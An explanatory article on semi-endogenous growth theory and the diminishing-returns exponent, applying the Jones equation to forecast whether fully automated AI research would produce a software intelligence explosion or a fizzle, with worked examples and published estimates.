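# Semi-endogenous growth models of AI software progress

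## What is semi-endogenous growth, and why is it applied to AI software?

Semi-endogenous growth is an economic theory of where long-run growth comes from. Researchers discover ideas that raise productivity, but each percentage gain takes more research than the one before, so growth holds steady only while research effort keeps rising. Charles Jones, now an economist at Stanford, proposed the theory in 1995 to explain the growth record of rich economies. Forecasters of artificial intelligence have since used its central equation, here called the Jones equation, to work out what would happen if AI systems did the research that improves AI systems.

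### A stock of ideas

Growth theorists use the word "idea" broadly, to include scientific laws, blueprints and software. Unlike most goods, ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at the same time. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of a spreadsheet program. Once somebody has written the code, a million workers can use it, whereas giving each of them a computer takes a million computers. Because ideas are nonrival, income per person depends on the total stock of ideas rather than the amount per person, and research adds to that stock.

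Paul Romer won a Nobel Prize in 2018 for building a theory of growth on this property. Earlier models, such as Robert Solow's of 1956, treated technology as coming from outside the economy. Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) treats it as the product of paid work. Firms spend money designing new goods and recover that cost by selling the goods for more than they cost to make. This kind of growth is called "endogenous" because it is explained by the decisions of people inside the model. In one of Romer's examples, a disk drive maker that builds a second factory and hires a second workforce doubles its output without paying for a second design. If it had also put twice the engineering time into the design, and the resulting drive held 50% more, its total output of storage would have tripled.

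In Romer's model, the number of new designs per year depends on how much skilled labour goes into research and how many designs already exist. An engineer today may have spent as many years in education as one a century ago, but is more productive because she can draw on a century of solved problems. Romer assumed that this advantage is proportional to the stock of designs, so doubling the stock doubles the rate at which each researcher produces new ones. A constant number of researchers can therefore sustain a constant growth rate. If a thousand researchers add two per cent to the stock this year, the same thousand will add two per cent to the larger stock next year, and every year after that.

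Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth depended on that proportionality and was "more like an assumption than a result". He assumed proportionality partly because it kept the mathematics simple and partly because he lacked recent evidence that research opportunities were running out. He left whether it held as an empirical question that theory could not settle.

### Jones's objection

If a constant number of researchers produces a constant rate of growth, then doubling the number of researchers should double the growth rate. Economists call this a scale effect, and Jones (1995) argued in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that the history of the industrialised countries contradicts it. The number of researchers rose enormously over the twentieth century, but growth did not speed up. Income per person in the United States has increased by around two per cent a year for some 150 years.

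Jones kept most of Romer's model but dropped the strict proportionality. In his version, researchers may still benefit from earlier discoveries, but not by enough to keep percentage improvements coming at the same pace. A research workforce of fixed size still makes progress, but at a falling percentage rate, so the workforce has to grow to keep the rate steady. Jones compares this to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which Alice has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is. An exponent, β, defined in the next section, sets how quickly percentage improvements get harder.

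Growth in these models is called "semi-endogenous" because it comes from research inside the economy, but its long-run rate depends on how fast the number of researchers can increase, and ultimately on population growth, which the model takes as given. If a country moves more of its people into research, its income grows faster for a time, sometimes for generations, and stays permanently higher, but its long-run growth rate does not change. Jones roughly estimates that population growth explains only about 0.3 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in American incomes since 1950. Much of the rest came from longer schooling, a rising share of people in research and a better allocation of talent, none of which can increase forever.

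Jones thinks better researchers are unlikely to substitute for more researchers. People have a limited number of years in which to learn, so education can raise a researcher's output to a higher level but can't keep raising it. Romer had drawn a related distinction between a skill, which is tied to one human body and dies with it, and a design, which anyone can copy. Both points concern human researchers, and neither would apply in the same way to a researcher that was itself software.

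### How much harder ideas have become

Defenders of models like Romer's replied to Jones that a growing economy makes more kinds of product, and if it spreads its additional researchers across them, the number working on each product may stay constant. A country's total research would then rise greatly with no rise in growth, even though research on each product was as productive as ever. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by looking at individual technologies and firms as well as the whole American economy.

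The working paper that preceded the article, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), sets out the method in full. For each case, they divided the percentage growth rate of some measure of technology, such as crop yield, by the "effective number of researchers" to get research productivity, which would stay constant if Romer's assumption held. In most cases they calculated the effective number of researchers by dividing spending on research and development by the wage of highly educated workers. Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. Its effective number of researchers is 1,000 in both years, but judging by spending alone, research effort would seem to have quadrupled.

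Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 35 per cent a year. That pace hardly changed between 1971 and 2014, but by the end of the period the semiconductor industry needed 18 times as many effective researchers to sustain it. Bloom and colleagues got multiples from eight to 26 when they changed whose research spending they counted.

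"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measured technology in the American economy as a whole by total factor productivity, the output produced from given amounts of labour and capital. Research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed somewhat, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. Research productivity also fell for most of the crops and diseases examined, and in more than 85 per cent of the firms sampled.

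Clancy's review of the later literature reports broad agreement that maintaining a constant percentage rate of progress has taken more and more research, although some critics dispute whether percentages are the right measure. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because total factor productivity can change for reasons that have little to do with technology, and official research figures omit much inventive work, such as most of the effort of starting a new company.

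Research productivity can fall steeply in a field where the returns to research are still high. These returns are the growth rate of a technology divided by the growth rate of the research input behind it. On a steady path, this ratio is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research input. In semiconductors, research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year, faster than in the economy at large, but the technology improved by 35 per cent a year. Chip density grew about five times as fast as research effort, which gives a return of about five. The return for the American economy is far lower. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, takes a figure of about 0.32 from the 2020 article, while Epoch's own replication gave about 0.25. At 0.32, research effort has to rise nearly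 ninefold for productivity to double without growth slowing down.

The return differs by a factor of more than ten between these two cases. The figure for the whole economy is therefore a poor guide to any single field, and measuring the return for AI research requires data from AI research itself.

### Software progress in AI

AI systems have improved partly because developers have trained them with more computing power, from better chips and larger clusters of chips. The rest of the improvement comes from software progress, which here means better training techniques, better architectures (the arrangement of calculations inside a model) and more efficient ways of implementing both.

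Software progress lets developers use less computing power to match an earlier result, or use the same computing power to build a system with abilities that earlier systems lacked. Suppose a laboratory finds a training method that can match last year's model with half the computation. It can keep the same performance and save computation, or use as much computation as before and get a better model.

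Researchers often combine hardware and software into one quantity, effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software using it. A laboratory with four times as many chips and software twice as efficient has eight times the effective compute. Software improvements that create new abilities are harder to measure this way than those that reduce the compute needed for existing ones. Researchers have to estimate how much more hardware the old methods would have needed to produce the same ability, and for some abilities no amount might have been enough.

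The economists' distinction between ideas and goods also applies to AI. A chip that is busy with one calculation is not available for another, while a better training algorithm can run on every chip in the world at once. Jones's theory can therefore be applied to AI by substituting the software level, meaning how much AI systems achieve with a given amount of hardware, for the stock of ideas, and the people who work on AI for the researchers. So far, this treats AI like other technologies, such as corn and semiconductors.

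### When the software does the research

AI software differs from other technologies because it might come to do research itself. In Jones's theory, the supply of researchers does not depend on the technology they improve. Better seed, for example, raises crop yields but does not produce plant breeders. If AI systems could do every task in AI research without human labour, a condition known as full automation, the researchers would be programs. Their number would depend on how many chips were available to run them and how much computation each one used.

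Suppose a data centre can run AI systems equivalent to 10,000 human researchers, and these systems find a way to do the same work with half the computation. The same chips can then run the equivalent of 20,000 researchers, all of whom can work on the next improvement. Epoch AI models research effort as the stock of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the AI systems running on it. A method that reduces the computation needed to train a model does not necessarily reduce the computation needed to run it, and only the second kind of reduction directly adds researchers.

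Economists had already considered machines that replace human researchers. Jones works through the extreme case, in which machines do all the work of producing goods and ideas. In the model, knowledge and income become infinite in a finite time, unless there is some best possible technology at which progress has to stop. The thought experiment about AI software is narrower, since it leaves the rest of the economy unchanged and holds the stock of chips fixed. Epoch AI regards the fixed stock as a cautious assumption, because in practice the number of chips would probably grow. The simple version is less cautious in treating thinking as the only input to research, since AI researchers also run experiments, which use computing power of their own.

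Each software improvement then adds to the supply of researchers but also makes the next improvement harder to find. If the first effect is stronger, each doubling of the software level takes less time than the last, without new hardware or human help, and the result is a software intelligence explosion. If the second is stronger, each doubling takes longer than the last, which Epoch AI, following the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, calls a "fizzle".

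The earlier figures imply very different rates of progress. Suppose that researchers never duplicated one another's work. If AI research had the same return as the American economy, each doubling of the software level would take nearly nine times as much effort as the one before, but the workforce would only double, so progress would soon become very slow. With the return found for chip density, the next doubling would take only about 15 per cent more effort, and the doubled workforce would finish it in little more than half the time.

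## How is the diminishing-returns exponent defined?

Jones's theory rests on one equation for the speed at which technology improves. Let A be the level of technology, which for AI means the software level, and let I be research input, the effort going into research at a given moment. The Jones equation is then

dA/dt = θ · I^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the amount by which A rises per unit of time. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to fit the equation to data, divide both sides by A to get a proportional growth rate:

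(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · I^λ · A^(−β)

### The constant and the two exponents

The constant θ sets the overall pace of research, and its value depends on the units. Counting researchers in thousands, or measuring software efficiency relative to its 2019 level instead of its 2012 level, changes θ but neither exponent.

The parallel-effort exponent, λ, determines how much faster research goes when more people work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.5, it raises the pace by only 41 per cent, and doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes". It occurs because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. A meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves, cited by Erdil and colleagues, found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind.

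The diminishing-returns exponent, β, determines how quickly percentage improvements get harder as technology advances. Each time A doubles, the growth rate a given research team can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β. If β is one, the growth rate halves. Assuming that λ is one, Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is about 3.1 for the American economy, so each doubling of productivity cuts the growth rate per researcher by a factor of almost nine.

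Jones wrote the equation with an exponent φ on the level of technology, where φ = 1 − β. His exponent describes how the absolute size of the next improvement depends on A. When φ is between zero and one, earlier discoveries help researchers, so a team of fixed size adds more to A each year than it did the year before. These additions grow more slowly than A does, however, so the percentage growth rate still falls, and ideas get harder to find in that sense. When φ is zero, earlier discoveries have no effect on research, and the team adds the same amount every year. When φ is negative, even the absolute additions shrink.

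Romer's model is the case in which β is zero and λ is one. The growth rate then no longer depends on the level of technology and equals θ · I, the scale effect to which Jones objected. If both exponents are zero, technology grows at the rate θ regardless of research input, which is the older assumption that technology comes from outside the economy.

### What research accumulates

The equation has an exact solution, which makes β easier to interpret. Moving everything that involves A to one side gives

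A^(β−1) · dA = θ · I^λ · dt

Integrating both sides from a time t₁ to a later time t₂ then gives

[A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β] / β = θ · ∫ I(t)^λ dt

The right side adds up research input over the period, after discounting each moment's input for duplication. The left side is the resulting rise in A^β. A given amount of discounted input raises A^β by the same amount whether it comes early or late in the field's history. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, therefore treats A^β as a measure of cumulative research net of duplication.

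Suppose β is 0.5, so that A^β is the square root of A. If a team of fixed size adds one to that square root every year and A starts at 1, A rises to 4, 9, 16 and 25 over the next four years. The yearly additions grow from 3 to 5, 7 and 9, while the growth rate falls from 300 per cent to 125, 78 and 56 per cent. Software keeps improving without more staff, but it does not grow exponentially.

In this solution, doubling A multiplies A^β by 2^β, so each doubling takes 2^β times as much discounted effort as the one before. That is 41 per cent more when β is 0.5 and twice as much when β is one. As β approaches zero, the effort per doubling becomes constant, as in Romer's model.

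### The return as a ratio of growth rates

The return to research, r, is λ divided by β. A higher λ raises r because additional researchers get more done, and a lower β raises r because research gets harder more slowly as technology advances. On a balanced growth path, where technology and research input each grow at a constant rate, those two growth rates are enough to calculate r.

To see why, write g_A for the growth rate of A and g_I for the growth rate of research input. Taking logarithms of the growth-rate equation and differentiating with respect to time gives

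d(ln g_A)/dt = λ · g_I − β · g_A

On a balanced growth path g_A does not change, so the left side is zero and λ · g_I equals β · g_A. Rearranging gives

r = λ/β = g_A / g_I

Suppose software triples every year while research input doubles. The formula uses continuous growth rates, so software grows at ln 3, about 1.10, and research input at ln 2, about 0.69. Their ratio is about 1.58. Dividing the annual percentage increases, 200 per cent by 100 per cent, would wrongly give 2. Counting doublings also gives 1.58, because software doubles about 1.58 times for each doubling of research input.

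The same identity lies behind Jones's link between population and long-run growth, which equals r times the growth rate of the research workforce.

Data from steady growth determine only the ratio of the exponents, λ/β, not their individual values. A return of 1.58 is consistent with both λ = 1 and β = 0.63, and λ = 0.5 and β = 0.32. The two pairs give the same forecast as long as research input keeps growing at its old rate, but very different forecasts if it jumps. If a laboratory suddenly had 16 times as many researchers, progress would initially be 16 times as fast under the first pair but only four times as fast under the second.

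Real data often have this limitation. In the US data that Bloom and colleagues used, productivity and research effort rose together, with a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 annual observations are only about as useful as three for telling λ and β apart. They estimated λ at 1.3 and β at 5.4, with standard errors of 0.8 and 2.5. Assuming λ was above zero, they could estimate the ratio λ/β much more precisely, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06. However, they could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that measured research effort had no effect on productivity.

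Dividing the growth rates can give the wrong value of r when growth is not on a balanced path. The clearest case is the chess program Stockfish, for which Erdil and colleagues had about a decade of detailed records. They measured research input by the number of tests developers ran each day on the project's testing platform. That number grew by 23 per cent a year and the program's software efficiency by 55 per cent, a ratio of 2.4. Fitting the equation to the full record gave an r of only about 0.83, with λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48.

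The equation for the change in g_A explains the gap. If software is growing faster than r times the growth of research input, the right side is negative and growth slows towards the balanced rate. With the values fitted for Stockfish, the balanced rate would be about 19 per cent a year, far below the 55 per cent observed. The adjustment is slow when λ · g_I is small, and here it would take roughly a decade, about as long as the record. A young field that started with easy improvements can therefore have a high ratio for years, even if its long-run return is modest.

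### Counting research cumulatively

Some forecasters define the return in terms of the total research done so far, instead of the research under way at a given time. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, defines r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. This definition suits a field in which effort has accumulated unevenly, because it does not use growth rates.

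The two definitions agree if research input has been growing exponentially for a long time. Suppose a field employs one researcher in its first year, then two, four, eight and sixteen. The running totals are 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 researcher-years, which come closer to doubling each year. Cumulative research soon grows at the same rate as current research, so it makes no difference which one is in the denominator.

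They also agree for any path of research input if researchers never duplicate one another's work (λ = 1). The Jones equation then implies that A^β is proportional to total research, provided the total is counted from the beginning of the field. Software therefore doubles 1/β times for each doubling of total research, and 1/β equals λ/β when λ = 1.

The definitions give different values when researchers duplicate each other's work and their number is not growing exponentially. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, so λ/β is one. If the workforce doubles every year, software doubles once for each doubling of cumulative research, matching λ/β. If the workforce stays constant, cumulative research still doubles between the tenth year and the twentieth, but software doubles twice. The additional work is done later instead of in parallel, so it adds no duplication. An estimate from a period of flat staffing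 would therefore be too high for a period when the number of researchers was growing rapidly. Forethought leaves out duplication when it projects software progress from r.

The cumulative definition is based on the claim that each doubling of total research effort produces a roughly constant number of doublings in software. Forethought supports this claim with a theoretical argument and an empirical one. The theoretical argument is that a field contains many separate problems whose difficulty varies by orders of magnitude. If researchers solve the easy ones first, and each solution improves software by some percentage, the claimed pattern should follow. The empirical argument is based on experience curves, in which a product's cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Transistors and solar panels have followed such curves for decades.

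The second argument is indirect because experience curves count units manufactured, and much of the effect may come from practice at manufacturing. Forethought acknowledges this and considers the relationship more plausible than the main alternatives, but it also identifies the relationship as one of the likelier sources of an error that would overturn its analysis.

### Converting between notations

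In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write the same model in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another. In the Jones equation, a one per cent rise in research input raises dA/dt by λ per cent, and a one per cent rise in A raises it by 1 − β per cent. Cunningham and colleagues let both elasticities change over time, so the Jones equation is the special case in which both are constant.

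The table converts the notations. The last column restates the example in which software triples while research input doubles, assuming no duplication.

| Source | Effect of existing technology | Effect of research input | Return to research | Example, with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | φ, equal to 1 − β | λ | λ / (1 − φ) | φ = 0.37, return 1.58 |
| Erdil and colleagues | β | λ | r = λ/β | β = 0.63, r = 1.58 |
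| Forethought | No separate symbol | No separate symbol | r, doublings of software per doubling of cumulative research | r = 1.58 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Elasticity of dA/dt to A, equal to 1 − β | Elasticity of dA/dt to research effort, equal to λ | Second elasticity divided by (1 − first elasticity) | Elasticities 0.37 and 1, return 1.58 |

Two conditions that both involve the number one are easy to confuse. In the simplest model of Cunningham and colleagues, where only humans do research, progress accelerates if the elasticity of dA/dt to A is above one. That requires a negative β, meaning that a fixed human workforce makes ever faster percentage gains. The condition for a software intelligence explosion is that r exceeds one, which can happen even when β is positive and ideas are getting harder to find.

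### Why the value depends on how software is measured

The Jones equation does not determine the scale on which to measure technology. Suppose research input doubles each year while A triples. An analyst who measures software by A calculates a return of ln 3 / ln 2, or 1.58. One who measures it by A² records a ninefold increase and calculates a return of ln 9 / ln 2, or 3.17, from the same history.

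Neither has made a mistake in fitting the equation, because the technology level A, as Tadepalli puts it, "has no natural units". If A obeys the Jones equation with exponent β, then A raised to any positive power k obeys it too, with exponent β/k. The value of λ stays the same, so the return becomes k times as large. Both versions fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind would not favour either.

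Erdil and colleagues narrow the choice of measure by arguing that the equation is appropriate for one that eventually grows exponentially when research input does. Chess players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, on which a fixed difference in points corresponds to a fixed chance of winning. Erdil and colleagues convert the rating gains of Stockfish, a chess engine, into efficiency, counting each gain of about 99 points as a doubling. If efficiency doubles at regular intervals, the rating rises by a constant number of points a year, which is a shrinking percentage. Under their rule, efficiency is therefore a suitable measure and the raw rating is not. The rule doesn't determine whether to use efficiency or its square, because both grow exponentially.

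Forecasters use r to judge whether better software supplies enough additional research labour to keep improvement going, so A has to be measured by the research labour that the software supplies on fixed hardware, as in Epoch AI's model. Values of r measured on any other scale must be converted before they can be meaningfully compared with 1.

The conversion requires one more exponent, η, defined so that the labour supplied by a given stock of chips rises in proportion to A^η. The converted return is η times r, or λη/β, which is the form Tadepalli uses for efficiency, and it is compared with one. If A measures training efficiency and r on that scale is 1.58, whether the converted return exceeds one depends on how the compute needed to run the model changes. If it falls as fast as the compute needed for training, η is one and the converted return is still 1.58. If the number of AI researchers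 that the chips can run rises only with the square root of training efficiency, η is 0.5 and the converted return is 0.79, below the threshold.

Published figures leave η uncertain. Forethought cites OpenAI's measurements for image recognition, in which the computation needed to run a system of given accuracy halved about every 15 months and the computation needed to train one halved about every 16. That suggests an η near one. For language models, it cites estimates that training computation halves about every eight months and the price of running a model halves about every 3.6 months. Those figures alone would put η above two, but cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins account for part of the fall in prices. Forethought settles on a halving time of about six months for both training and running computation.

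When AI systems gain new abilities, Forethought counts the improvement as a doubling of software if it raises the systems' total cognitive output as much as doubling their efficiency would. This definition puts A in the right units, but applying it still requires judging how many copies of the old system could replace one copy of a cleverer system.

Cunningham and colleagues define A as the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given level. The computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has fallen by a factor of 700 in seven years. For a rough calculation, they assume that efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, which gives a return of ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. To find where AI research stands relative to the threshold, they multiply this return by two separate elasticities, which measure how much capabilities rise with training efficiency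 and how much research effort rises with capabilities. A return of one therefore does not by itself put AI research at the threshold.

Each of these elasticities also depends on an arbitrary scale, but their product does not. Cunningham and colleagues define capabilities as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. They estimate that a one per cent gain in efficiency raises capabilities by about 6.5 per cent. If they had used the square of that measure, the 6.5 would have become 13 and the elasticity of research effort with respect to capabilities would have halved, leaving the product unchanged.

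Research input also needs a common scale, because AI and human researchers have to enter the equation in the same units. Cunningham and colleagues combine people and several kinds of computing power into an index that doubles when every input doubles. λ then captures any tendency for a larger research programme to be less productive per unit of input. An analyst who built that tendency into the index instead would record slower growth in research input and a higher return from the same history.

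## Why does a return above one separate acceleration from a fizzle?

Better software means more AI researchers, but the problems left for them to solve are harder. One substitution in the Jones equation shows where these two effects cancel.

### Substituting AI researchers into the equation

Assume full automation and a fixed stock of chips. In Epoch AI's model, and in Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), research input is then

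I = C · A

where C is the computing power devoted to research and A is the research labour that each unit of it supplies.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give two justifications for this proportionality. If all software progress reduces the compute needed to run AI systems, the same chips can run proportionally more of them. If it all reduces the compute needed to train them, a developer can use the saved compute to train more capable systems. In the second case, the proportionality holds only if the effective number of researchers rises in line with training efficiency, an assumption that Chan and colleagues call "potentially questionable".

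Putting C · A in place of I gives

dA/dt = θ · (C · A)^λ · A^(1−β) = θ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate of software:

g = θ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Since θ and C are constants, the growth rate can change only through A^(λ−β). If λ is smaller than β, the exponent is negative and growth slows as software improves, which is a fizzle. If λ equals β, the growth rate stays constant and software improves exponentially on fixed hardware. If λ is larger than β, every improvement raises the growth rate, which leads to a software intelligence explosion.

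If β is positive, λ > β is equivalent to r = λ/β > 1. Doubling software doubles the workforce, which multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ. It also makes further percentage gains harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^β. When r = 1, the two factors are equal.

Whether progress accelerates does not depend on the number of chips. A lab with ten times the computing power makes faster progress at any given software level, but its progress still slows down if r is below one.

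### How long each doubling takes

Integrating the growth equation gives the time that software needs to double:

T = (1 − 2^(β−λ)) / ((λ−β) · g)

Here g is the growth rate when the doubling begins. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next one takes 2^(β−λ) times as long.

When λ exceeds β, the ratio is below one and the doubling times shrink like the terms of the series 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never adds up to more than 2. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite period. With g₀ as the starting growth rate, the software level in the equation reaches infinity after

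t* = 1 / ((λ−β) · g₀)

Economists call this hyperbolic growth. Suppose λ−β is 0.39 and software initially grows at a pace that would triple it every year. Then g₀ is ln 3, about 1.10, and t* is 1/(0.39 × 1.10), or 2.3 years. The table compares this path with two others that start at the same pace.

| λ−β | First doubling | Second doubling | Software level after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
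| −0.39 | 8.7 months | 11.4 months | 2.5 times the start | 4.9 times |
| 0 | 7.6 months | 7.6 months | 3 times | 9 times |
| 0.39 | 6.6 months | 5.1 months | 4.2 times | 146 times |

The doubling time implied by the starting growth rate is easy to confuse with the length of the first doubling, which is shorter because growth is already speeding up. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculate the difference for λ−β = 0.39. If software starts at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months, the first doubling takes 3.94 months and t* is 16.65 months. If the first doubling itself takes 4.5 months, t* is 19 months.

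After a year, the three paths in the table are still too close for an observer to tell apart easily. Li and colleagues derive an approximate formula for how many improvements an observer must see to distinguish acceleration from a steady pace. Its assumptions favour the observer, who sees every improvement when it happens and knows both the starting rate and the acceleration to look for. If each improvement raises software by ten per cent and λ−β is 0.39, the observer needs about 29 improvements for a five per cent chance of error. By then software would be about 15 times better, and roughly two-thirds of the time to t* would have passed.

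Forecasters do not expect software to become infinitely good. Chan and colleagues read the infinity as the point where the model breaks down. Ord compares the model to exponential growth in biology, which describes a population's early growth well but fails as the population runs out of room. The date t* still measures how quickly progress speeds up, since the growth rate at time t is g₀ / (1 − t/t*). Progress is ten times as fast as at the start when 90 per cent of the time to t* has passed, and a hundred times as fast at 99 per cent.

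### AI systems that write papers

Forethought illustrates the threshold with AI systems that improve software by writing research papers. They start at one paper a month, and each doubling of software doubles their output. The first doubling takes two papers, so it takes two months.

In one version of the example, each doubling requires three times as many papers as the one before, so the first takes 2 papers, the second 6 and the third 18. The systems write two papers a month during the second doubling and four a month during the third, so the second takes three months and the third takes four and a half. Their writing speed doubles each time, but the number of papers required triples, so each doubling takes one and a half times as long as the last.

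In the other version, each doubling requires only one and a half times as many papers as the last: 2, then 3, then 4.5. These doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1.1 months. Because each doubling takes 75 per cent as long as the one before, any number of them takes no more than eight months in total.

Ideas get harder to find in both versions. In the Jones equation, with no duplication of work, 2^β is 3 in the fizzle and 1.5 in the explosion. β is therefore about 1.58 in the fizzle and 0.58 in the explosion, and r is about 0.63 and 1.71, respectively.

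Forethought also considers cases in which the first doubling after full automation takes one month. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the last. Five doublings still take less than ten months and make software about 30 times better. At the recent pace, which Forethought puts at one doubling every six months, the same gain would take two and a half years. With r at 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, so ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take less than three months.

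The threshold determines whether progress speeds up or slows down after full automation. The initial jump in speed from automation depends instead on how many AI researchers the available chips can run on the first day. A fizzle can therefore follow a period of very rapid progress.

### Why the return alone does not give the speed

Two fields with the same return can accelerate at different rates. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.8 in one field, while λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4 in another. The return is 1.25 in both, so both accelerate, but λ−β is twice as large in the first.

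| | λ = 1, β = 0.8 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research, r | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| λ−β | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 87% | 93% |
| Doublings until progress is ten times as fast | 16.6 | 33.2 |
| t*, if software starts by tripling yearly | 4.6 years | 9.1 years |

The number of doublings matters because software may reach a limit before completing them. A tenfold speed-up requires software to become 100,000 times better in the first field and ten billion times better in the second. If a physical limit on software lay between those figures, progress in the second field would never become ten times as fast, even though its return started above one.

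Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, build this distinction into their notation. When research labour is the only input, their formula for the length of each doubling relative to the last is

2^(λ · (1/r − 1))

Each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Because β is λ/r, the sign of the exponent depends only on r, and λ scales its size. Historical data usually determine r better than λ, so it is easier to estimate whether progress would accelerate than how sharply.

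Ord uses r for the whole exponent on A, 1+λ−β, rather than for λ/β, so values of r from different papers may not be directly comparable. Both quantities are above one exactly when progress accelerates, but their values usually differ. In the first field above, 1+λ−β is 1.2 and λ/β is 1.25.

### The time to a tenfold speed-up

In a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, with co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, Chan and colleagues apply the formulas to the average of the central estimates from a study of three AI subfields. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r = 1.39 and λ−β = 0.39.

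Each doubling of software then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5 times, which is a gain of more than 350-fold. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, the recent doubling time of training efficiency. Nine doublings would therefore take about 17 months in total. By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take around five weeks.

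This result uses a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research. Normally λ accounts for duplicated work, which keeps the pace from doubling. Tadepalli and Ord both restrict λ to one or less. With λ at 1 and the same return, λ−β falls to 0.28, and a tenfold speed-up takes about 12 doublings and 23 months.

But the starting pace is probably too slow. It comes from a period when people did most of the research, whereas Chan and colleagues estimate that after full automation, one developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. All the times in the calculation are proportional to the length of the first doubling, so if that doubling took one month instead of 4.5, the 17 months would become about four.

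Neither adjustment changes whether progress accelerates or fizzles, because that depends on r. The value of r is uncertain, and its 90 per cent ranges for two of the three subfields extend below one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the same ratio and concludes that the evidence is inconclusive, but that hyperbolic software growth is plausible enough to prepare for.

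### The general condition

The threshold does not depend on the form of the Jones equation. Cunningham and colleagues state it as a condition on one elasticity. With hardware and human labour fixed, progress accelerates if a one per cent rise in A raises dA/dt by more than one per cent. If dA/dt rises by exactly one per cent, it rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate stays the same. If it rises by less, the growth rate falls.

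This elasticity adds up every route by which better software affects research. The simple model has two routes. Existing technology affects research directly, with an elasticity of 1−β. It also enlarges the AI workforce, with an elasticity of one, and the workforce affects research with an elasticity of λ. The sum, 1−β+λ, exceeds one when λ exceeds β. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the same condition in Jones's notation as φ + λ > 1.

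The general version is useful because real elasticities may change as software improves, so the condition can hold for a while and then fail, producing what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computation, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Efficiency rises quickly at first, but it could never more than double, because even if the improved process eventually needed no computation, the other would still use half the original amount.

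Tadepalli distinguishes acceleration at a given moment from a lasting explosion. Momentary acceleration requires only that the elasticity be above one at the current software level. An explosion, as Tadepalli defines it, requires the elasticity to stay above one by some minimum margin however far software improves. In the simple model the elasticity is constant, so the two conditions are equivalent.

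### Acceleration without infinity

In the Jones equation, any growth that keeps accelerating also reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of equations in which dA/dt is proportional to a power of A. If dA/dt equals A · ln A, the growth rate is ln A, which rises without limit as software improves, but too slowly for A to reach infinity at any finite date.

Ord tests whether A reaches infinity in finite time by adding up the time needed for each small increase in A from its starting level. If dA/dt = f(A), the total is the integral of 1/f(A), which is finite when f(A) is A^1.39 and infinite when f(A) is A · ln A. In the second case, the elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A is 1 + 1/ln A, which stays above one for A > 1 but approaches it as A grows. This path meets Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration at every level of A but doesn't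 meet Tadepalli's stricter definition of an explosion.

Rising growth rates are therefore weak evidence of hyperbolic growth. In Ord's example, a measure of AI progress grows by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow faster than any exponential but would not reach infinity in finite time.

Equations like A · ln A are a narrow class, and Ord would treat them as a minor exception if feedback were instantaneous. But feedback takes time, because researchers have to design an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work before it can contribute to the next round. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds can take place before any given date, so progress cannot reach infinity no matter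 how much each round adds.

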